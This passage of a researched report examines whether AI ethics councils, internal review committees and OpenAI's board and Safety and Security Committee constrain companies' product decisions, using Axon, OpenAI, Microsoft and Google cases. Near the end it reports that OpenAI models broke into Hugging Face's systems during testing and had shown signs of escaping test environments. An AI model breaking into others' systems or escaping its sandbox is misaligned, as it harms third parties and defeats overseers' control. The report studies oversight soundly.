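Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. An Axon executive vice president leads the council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. Axon would not make members available for interviews and did not say directly whether they were advising on the drone.

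The old board's reports had disappeared from the company's website too, but the Policing Project still had them. The former members could also publish their findings on the drone, because the confidentiality agreements they had signed did not cover what Axon had already made public. If Smith had not announced the plan, they might have had to keep much of it confidential.

Axon's 2019 restraint on face recognition outlasted the board. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that looked for about 7,000 people on a watch list. Axon called the test early research rather than a product launch. Friedman objected that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside scrutiny.

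The board had expected to judge when face recognition was ready for use on cameras, but by 2025 Axon could decide that without the board. The board had never called for a permanent ban, and better accuracy would address part of its objection.

### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* reports eight members, from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. A later version of OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists six. It leaves out Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford and gives no reason for the change.

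The council's job is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of ChatGPT and of OpenAI's video app, Sora. OpenAI keeps the final say, writing in its announcement, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The announcement does not mention pay.

OpenAI gives one example of the members' influence. Before the council formally existed, the company consulted some of them about parental controls for ChatGPT. They helped it choose which controls to build first, and their comments shaped the tone of the messages it sends parents when a teenager may be in distress. Their advice may have improved the messages, but it did not require OpenAI to give up anything it wanted.

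The council faced a harder test hours after OpenAI introduced it, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. Many people criticised the plan, and Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the feature, known as adult mode, and all the members objected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, they expected erotic chats to make some users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and expected minors to get round the age checks. Some users had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and one member said erotic chats could turn it into a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had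 told the council beforehand that such concerns would not stop the feature.

They had good reason to worry, because OpenAI's age-checking system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have let about 12 million of them into adult mode.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode, saying that it wanted to work on other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. It still intended to release the feature, but later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. As of September 2026 adult mode had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

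OpenAI eventually did what its advisers wanted and gave up a feature that Altman had expected to bring growth and revenue, but it's doubtful that their advice was the reason. In January, when the council was the main source of outside advice, the company was determined to continue. By late March, investors and employees had objected as well. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) also reports that engineers had difficulty training models that had previously avoided erotic content.

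OpenAI was also cutting other projects. It shut down Sora in the same week that it shelved adult mode, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI might have dropped adult mode to narrow its range of products even if no one had objected on ethical grounds.

The council may still have helped indirectly. The press reported its warning in March, apparently after OpenAI postponed the feature but before it put the feature on hold indefinitely. A unanimous objection from the company's own experts would have been useful to any investor or employee arguing against the feature. The minutes of OpenAI's discussions that month might show whether anyone used it.

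OpenAI announced a second group, the Frontier Risk Council, in December 2025. The council would bring experienced cybersecurity specialists into close contact with OpenAI's teams, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. OpenAI needed this expertise because it expected its coming models to be much better at hacking. No disagreement between the council and the company has become public, so the council's influence is unknown. Neither group has the authority of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of directors.

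### When advice became expensive

Most of the advice that these companies are known to have followed let them keep the product they wanted. The best counterexample is Axon's decision on face recognition, which lasted about six years. Advisers told one company to drop Taser drones and another to drop adult mode. Each product had been championed by the company's chief executive, and both companies at first continued with them.

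In each of those disputes the chief executive also publicly announced the plan before the advisers had considered it. That made their advice harder to follow, because the company would have to reverse itself in public as well as give up the product. Axon had promised to consult its board before such announcements, but the board had no way to enforce the promise.

Public resignations at Axon achieved something that a year of private work had not. The company could ignore the vote without consequence because hardly anyone knew about it, but the nine resignations made national news. OpenAI's case suggests that publicity may matter more than resignation itself, since the council's objection became known through a newspaper. In all three reversals, the companies also faced pressure from others. Google faced a petition from its employees, Axon faced a public outcry, and OpenAI faced concern from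 investors and staff. With so few cases, it's impossible to tell how much the advisers contributed.

Members can also use resignation to put pressure on a company only once. The nine who resigned from Axon's board lost what they had called an "unparalleled view" of products that police suppliers were still considering. Their successors worked under a company executive and published nothing that The Markup could find. If the nine had stayed, they might have had a say in the 2025 face-recognition test, though Axon could have ignored them again while still using their names.

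## Do ethics teams and review committees inside companies change products?

Internal review committees work mostly out of public view, so the evidence about them comes mainly from companies' own reports and from interviews with employees.

### How a review runs at Microsoft

Microsoft has reviewed what it calls "sensitive uses" of AI since 2017. At first the work belonged to the Aether Committee, a group of the company's own experts whose name stands for AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research. A central department, the Office of Responsible AI, now runs it. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of 2024, employees must refer a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

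- seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as software that decides who gets healthcare first might;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict someone's human rights, as cameras in public spaces might.

A review then goes through these steps:

1. The product team writes an assessment of the project's likely effects, with help from a "Responsible AI Champion", a colleague trained in the company's rules.
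2. If a criterion seems to apply, the team refers the project to the Sensitive Uses team, which confirms whether it needs a review.
3. The reviewers and the product team work out what could go wrong. They may bring in testers who try to make the product misbehave.
4. Particularly high-impact cases also go to a panel with expertise in human rights, social science, privacy and security.
5. The reviewers issue requirements for that project, which often go beyond Microsoft's general rules.

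Reviewers at Microsoft could set conditions for ordinary projects, but executives had the last word on the hardest cases. *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a Microsoft training page, describes an earlier version of the process in which cases went from a working group to the Aether Committee. The committee advised the company's senior leaders, who decided novel, high-impact cases. It often gave them several options and the trade-offs of each, according to *Presentation (2018) on Aether Committee, with slide* (2018).

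Microsoft counted more than 900 referrals from 2019 to the end of 2023, including 300 in 2023. By June 2026 the total had passed 1,900, with more than 450 in the previous twelve months, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). In the same twelve months, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through a broader review before release.

These figures count the cases that employees submitted, not the products that reviewers altered or stopped. Referrals could rise because the reviewers gained influence or because Microsoft was building more AI.

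### What Microsoft's reviews changed

The company's case studies describe changes to particular products. For Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report, Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists the safeguards that the product team added to meet the reviewers' requirements. The feature is off by default, and its text can't enter a patient's record until a radiologist approves it. The team behind a voice version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant added a filter that blocks speech that differs too much from the available voices, so that the assistant can't easily imitate a real person.

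Both changes probably made the products safer, but both products went on sale. Hospitals might have refused a tool that wrote in medical records without a doctor's approval, so Microsoft might have needed that safeguard anyway. Microsoft also chose which cases to publish.

A refused sale would be better evidence. In April 2018 Eric Horvitz, a director of Microsoft's research laboratories, told a conference that the Aether Committee "has teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off", GeekWire reported. He said Microsoft had limited how customers could use the technology in other sales, for example by banning its use for face recognition. He named no customers, and Microsoft gave GeekWire no further details. CIO Dive described the lost buyers as potential customers whose plans would have violated Microsoft's human rights commitments.

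A year later the company's president, Brad Smith, gave examples, which Reuters reported. A California police force had wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over, and Microsoft had declined because it expected the software to misidentify women and minorities too often. It had agreed to supply a prison, where it considered the risks more limited. These look like the traffic-stop and prison cases on Microsoft's training page, which went to Aether's working group. If they are the same cases, the committee took part in at least one refusal.

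Outsiders still can't check how much money Microsoft gave up, or whether the committee persuaded executives who would otherwise have made the sale. Smith was publicly calling for laws on face recognition in 2018, so he may not have needed much persuading. Microsoft repeated the general claim in a 2023 report, saying it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

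### What employees told researchers

Three interview studies give a less flattering picture of this kind of work, though they cover many companies and keep them anonymous.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks and workshops. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) held interviews from July to September 2023 with 17 people who worked with AI in health, finance, government and other fields.

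The samples are small, and people chose whether to take part. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. These refusals may have excluded the worst accounts, but contented employees may also have had less reason to talk. One of the four researchers worked at Google.

In the two studies of technology companies, product teams tended to agree with ethics staff but not do what they recommended. Open hostility was rare. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it, because measuring it doesn't interfere with anyone's work. One team got a fairness measure built into the system its company used to test product changes, but could not make anyone act on the results.

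The interviews point to several reasons for this.

Product managers control the launch schedule, and many bring in the ethics staff only when the model is finished. By then it's too late for changes such as collecting better training data, so the ethics staff ask for smaller fixes or agree to wait for a later version. At one company with well-defined ethics guidelines, an applied scientist who joined a major project three months before its launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

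**Metrics.** Employees earn promotions by raising numbers such as revenue or monthly users. A former intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged told Ali and colleagues that his team, which worked on slowing down harmful activity, had to prove that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting. He never saw anyone manage it. Harm that a company avoids doesn't appear in its figures, which also makes it hard for an ethics team to defend its budget.

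Without formal authority, ethics staff rely on knowing the right engineers and managers, and they have to rebuild those relationships when the company rearranges its teams. For example, one intern had three bosses in three months.

**Dependence on a senior ally.** An executive who cares about the work can provide staff and money and side with the ethics team against a product manager, but few executives have much reason to. One former ethics worker said that no vice-president would defend her team for getting in the way of a launch. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off before or after their interviews.

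If a company's review process doesn't require anyone to raise concerns, a person who raises one can look like an obstacle. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and had no protection. Interviewees thought raising concerns was riskier for people from marginalised groups, who were also often the most committed to the work.

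Ethics staff found ways round some of these obstacles. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help engineers build a better product. Others pointed to a coming law or a recent scandal. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic version a company can release. A speech recognition system that fails for people with certain accents gets attention because it is also a bad product. A product that works well but harms people who aren't its customers is harder to argue against on these grounds, unless a law forbids it.

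Several people in the sample did not want more power. They thought their job was to supply good information, and that product managers should make the final decision because those managers also had to consider cost and usefulness.

### Committees that can refuse

Hadley and colleagues found stronger committees in other industries. Eight of their 17 interviewees worked at organisations with a board that reviewed algorithms. Five of those boards, three in health and two in finance, could stop a project. The other three, one in health, one at a technology company and one in government, had no decision-making power.

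At one financial firm, approval could be almost instant for a low-risk model but took two weeks to a month for a complex one. At one health organisation, the process could take more than a year. Delays that long are a real drawback, yet two interviewees, from health and finance, said their organisations would not compromise on reviews even when they were expensive. But 13 of the 17 interviewees named the tension between responsible AI and profit as a problem.

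Even the strong boards had trouble showing that they did any good. Some counted the reviews they had completed or the tools they had registered. One interviewee in finance measured success by the absence of public failures, though a firm with no board could also avoid them by luck.

The interviews are more than three years old, and the law has changed since. The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Before the bans took effect, Microsoft questioned its engineering teams about products already on the market, prohibited the banned uses internally and rewrote its contracts to forbid customers from using its services for social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour. This fits what Ahlawat and colleagues heard about how persuasive legal arguments are inside companies. But Microsoft had to obey the law, so it is harder to tell how much its ethics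 staff influenced these changes.

Microsoft has also tried to speed up its process and make it safer for employees to object. Employees now answer a short set of factual questions, and software assigns the requirements that fit their product. This could reduce late reviews, because teams can learn the rules early. But it relies on people who want to launch a product to describe its risks accurately, which may be why Microsoft added quality checks. The company has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI. Finding out whether employees trust the new policy would take another round of interviews.

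### Does reading a code of ethics help?

A written code of ethics is much cheaper than a committee. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested one in a 2018 experiment, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* It was the newly revised code of the ACM, the main professional association for computer scientists.

In one study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers made an ethical decision in each of eleven short scenarios. The researchers showed some participants a code of ethics and told them to consider it. Their answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount from those of participants who did not see the code.

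This is the only randomised experiment among the studies discussed here, so it can separate the effect of reading the code from differences between people who read codes and people who don't. But it tested only a single reading before some hypothetical choices. Participants in the experiment had no deadline or boss, and couldn't be punished for ignoring the code. A company that trains its staff on a code for years and dismisses people who break it might get a different result. The experiment is still evidence against expecting engineers to behave differently just because their company has published its principles.

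### Comparing companies with and without committees

The surveys that come closest to comparing companies with and without ethics committees mostly cover business results, as reported by executives. In a survey by the market research firm IDC, cited in Microsoft's 2025 report, more than 75% of those who used responsible AI tools to manage risk said the tools had helped with matters such as privacy and reputation. That figure leaves out companies without such tools, and it relies on buyers' opinions of what they bought. A 2025 survey by the consultancy EY did compare companies. Those with measures such as real-time monitoring and oversight committees more often reported improvements in revenue growth and costs. But a profitable company can more easily afford a committee, and higher revenue doesn't mean safer products.

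Better data on harm would have a similar problem. Suppose committees have no effect, but banks launch a harmful AI product 10% of the time, because regulators watch them closely, and start-ups do so 40% of the time. Suppose also that most banks have a committee and most start-ups do not.

| | With a committee | Without a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 8 of 80 launch a harmful product | 2 of 20 |
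| Start-ups | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| All companies | 16 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

Companies with committees could look less than half as likely to cause harm even if the committees did nothing. Hadley and colleagues found that the boards with the most power were in industries that already had a strong culture of regulation, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

A useful committee can also appear harmful if the company set it up because of a recent scandal, or if it finds more harm because it has started looking.

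A more convincing study would compare similar projects within one company. Microsoft's referral criteria are a rough cutoff, and some projects must have narrowly qualified for review while others narrowly missed it. If those that narrowly qualified later caused fewer complaints, the review would be a likely reason. Only Microsoft has the records to make this comparison.

### Teams that companies cut or dissolved

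Several of the best-known ethics and safety teams no longer exist. The companies usually explained that they were moving the work elsewhere.

At Google, the two leaders of a research team on ethical AI lost their jobs within three months of each other. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after Google told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. Google said the paper fell short of its standards and that she had resigned. Gebru said Google had fired her. In February 2021 Google fired her colleague Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. The team survived, but people interviewed by Ali and colleagues still cited Gebru's departure as a warning. In early 2024 Wired reported that Google had split up a different group, the Responsible Innovation team, which checked products against the company's AI principles.

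Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022 and said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to the group building generative AI products. Meta said this would bring them closer to product development.

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, during layoffs of 10,000 people. The newsletter Platformer reported that a 2020 reorganisation had cut the team from about 30 people to seven. It also reported that an executive had then told staff of heavy pressure from senior leaders to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. The team had warned that Microsoft's new image generator could harm artists by copying their styles, and had suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that the company adopted none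 of the team's suggestions before it released the tool in test countries, but Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI after the closure, and the number of people working on responsible AI across the company grew from 350 to more than 400 in the second half of 2023, according to *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year* (Nguyen, 2024).

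OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. In October 2024 OpenAI broke up another group, which had advised on how ready the company and the world were for more powerful AI. In February 2026 it disbanded its small Mission Alignment team and described the move as routine reorganisation.

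Some evidence supports the companies' explanation. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that they did their best work when they joined a project early, and people inside a product group hear about projects early. But a reviewer who moves into that group may start reporting to a manager with a launch date to meet, while a separate team can object without asking that manager first. Whom ethics staff report to matters more here than how many of them there are, and companies seldom publish their reporting lines.

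### Google's pledge on weapons

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone video for the Pentagon. The principles listed uses of AI that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

The principles may have cost Google money that October, when it withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. It probably would not have won anyway, since many observers expected Amazon to win.

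On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list of forbidden uses. In a post that day, James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it doesn't rule out weapons.

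Google dropped the pledge easily, whether or not its reasons were good. The pledge had lasted more than six years, during a period when few people outside the company were pressing Google to drop it. No contract or law required Google to keep it, and the employees who had fought for it in 2018 had no vote on its removal.

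## Could OpenAI's non-profit board and safety committee stop the company?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it set up a business in 2019 to raise money, it left the non-profit's directors in legal control, so they could dismiss the chief executive, which no advisory board can do. They dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later. OpenAI has since given a committee of the same board the narrower power to hold back individual models, and the committee's chair says it has formally used that power twice.

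### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The non-profit's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The directors chose their own successors. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat.

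On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts. They gave staff and investors no examples of what he had concealed.

Over the weekend, investors pressed the directors to take Altman back. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. By then the directors had appointed two interim chief executives in three days. On November 21 they agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman.

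### Why legal control was not enough

No court or investor overruled the directors, and they could lawfully have refused to give in. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. But if it had collapsed, most of the staff would have continued their work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and the non-profit would have had no control over what they did there.

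As Roberto Tallarita argued, a board's power to dismiss the chief executive is weak when staff and money can move elsewhere. How weak depends on the dispute. In 2023, Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees, and nearly all of them wanted Sam Altman back. Employees would be less likely to quit over a two-month delay to one model than over the loss of a popular chief executive.

The directors may also have lost because they prepared badly. They had no permanent successor ready, and they gave employees, who knew the chief executive, no details of the accusation against him. If a fuller explanation would have kept half the staff, a future board could use the same power more successfully.

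### Did the directors act over safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it.

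Toner gave a different account on a podcast that May. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She and McCauley also wrote in *The Economist* that their experience had convinced them that AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit. Piedmont Exedra reported that three witnesses at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, including a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

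These accounts are partly compatible. Directors who doubt what the chief executive tells them about safety checks have lost trust in him, and that is also a safety problem because they depend on him for information. Still, nobody has identified a dangerous product that the directors were trying to block. The dismissal tested whether they could replace the chief executive, which is much harder than making him delay a product.

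### From advice to a power to delay

The new board created the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, two weeks after the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Altman. Five senior employees joined them, including the heads of preparedness and security. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

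So Altman was helping to advise the board about precautions he was responsible for. The employees on the committee worked for him. They knew much more about the models than the outside directors did, but the committee could have consulted them without making them members.

That September the board changed the committee's membership and powers. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it became an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Altman left the committee. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the leaders had dealt with its concerns. OpenAI (2025) repeated the claim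 that releases could be delayed the following February.

This was a real increase in power, but it came from a board resolution, which the board can replace.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

A dispute about the non-profit's future made the committee's powers harder to remove. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a conventional public benefit corporation alongside a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She had opened a review that October and worked with her counterpart in California. OpenAI agreed under pressure from both to leave the non-profit in control.

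In October 2025 the two states agreed not to object to the revised plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set these conditions, among others:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
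- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. A contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
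- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company or to the loss of its right to appoint directors.

The rule about the mission is stricter than Delaware law, which ordinarily requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance competing interests. At least on paper, an OpenAI director would violate the company's charter by voting to release a risky model because a delay would cost too much.

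Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The main change is that state officials can now enforce them. California can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's written consent. However, the foundation can change the committee's authority without the attorney general's approval, though the California agreement requires advance notice.

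Experts disagreed about how much the committee would do. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. If Toner's account is right, the directors tried to do so in 2023 but failed.

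What the committee can block depends partly on what counts as "safety and security". Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns ranged from biological weapons to chatbots' effects on people's mental health. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has to accept such a broad reading. For example, if a chatbot made lonely users dependent on it, the company's managers might call that a product decision even if Kolter considered it a safety matter.

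### How OpenAI decides on a release

The company's management still makes the first decision about each model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the procedure for models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three dangers under the framework: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

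Suppose OpenAI has a new model that might give real help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a known biological weapon. That would put it at the "High" threshold, and OpenAI could release it only with adequate safeguards. The decision would go through these steps:

1. Employees run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, and write a report on what it can do.
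2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can ask for more evidence first, such as laboratory studies by outsiders.
3. If the model has crossed it, employees write a second report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users or restricting who gets access.
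4. The group recommends a release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. Altman, or a person he designates, decides. He can accept the remaining risk, and he can act without the group.
6. The Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review his decision. The board can reverse it.

Altman or his designee also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, who serve one-year terms. The group can put an unwelcome recommendation in writing, and employees can ask for a summary of it, but the group can't delay a launch. The safety committee is the first body in the chain whose members don't work for Altman.

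The framework says only that the committee "can" review decisions, so it doesn't clearly require the company to wait for a review. But the approval right in the California agreement implies that the company must wait, at least on major releases.

The power to halt a model that meets the thresholds also matters because management has some influence over those thresholds. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements. OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A committee that could only check compliance with the company's rules would have to approve a launch that met the lowered requirements.

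The framework dates from April 2025, before the agreements with the states, and doesn't mention the committee's power to go beyond the thresholds. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May 2026, the company had published a second set of rules to comply with Californian and European law. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, managers present material changes to those rules to the committee for oversight, but release decisions still follow the earlier procedure.

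The committee also depends on tests that other people run. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Two boards with nearly the same members

At the start of September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The exception was Kolter, because both states had insisted that the safety committee's chair stay off the company's board. He can attend its meetings and see its papers, but he can't vote.

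Directors who sit on both boards have two sets of duties. On the company's board, they have to consider stockholders' interests when discussing financing or sales, but when they oversee the company on the foundation's board, they are supposed to think only of the mission. Their duty on safety is the same in both roles, but they still have to recognise when a profitable plan raises a safety question. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

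Six of the ten directors, including Altman, also have commercial ties to OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo sits on the safety committee, and his company Quora is a major OpenAI customer, so a delayed model could inconvenience his own business. But a commercial tie doesn't show how a director will vote. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and of the four directors who did, only he kept his seat.

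The states gave the foundation a year to find a second director who would serve on its board but not on the company's. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's institute for testing AI models. The foundation says he will keep the government post but stay out of all matters there that concern OpenAI and all model evaluations.

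In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15% risk over three years that rapid progress in AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

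His arrival gives the committee a second technical expert, and it would be awkward for OpenAI if he resigned in protest. But the other members could still outvote him and Kolter. If D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone are all still on the committee, three of its five members also sit on the company's board.

### What the committee is known to have done

Kolter would not tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He gave more detail when he testified at the Musk trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's questions or requests for data before its final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback.

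This is the best public evidence that the committee changes what OpenAI does. The formal requests suggest that the company's managers wanted to release two models sooner, and the lack of pushback suggests that they complied. Kolter had some reason to present the committee as effective, since Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission, but he was testifying under oath about events that other people at the company had witnessed.

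The testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, why, and for how long. A week's delay might have little effect on OpenAI's business, while three months could let a rival take its customers. The company's own staff might also have found the same problems and postponed the launches without the committee. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. No one has reported a case in which the committee stopped a model for good.

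OpenAI also does not clearly credit the committee for the company's most visible act of caution, a pause in some of its training in August 2026. The pause came after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. Neither OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) nor its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions the committee.

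The break-in also showed a limit to the power over releases, because the models did the damage before OpenAI had released them. The committee's remit covers development too, but it can act only on problems it knows about. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier signs that models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

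A committee of part-time directors needs staff to find such things out. When the agreements were new, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the non-profit Encode, said he was "cautiously optimistic", provided the committee could hire people. Nearly a year later he and four others signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no public evidence that the foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor testified at the trial that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

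The foundation could ask the company for more help. The California agreement requires the company to provide, without charge, the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, and gives the foundation's board the final say if the two disagree. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which would receive the request.

The committee can also learn about problems from employees. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed appealed to the committee and two other groups in an open letter. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had tried to follow the company's rules for working with outside experts. This is only their side of the dispute. If they are right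 about their colleagues, the committee will hear about fewer problems. The published agreements don't mention any power to review dismissals.

### What if the company refused?

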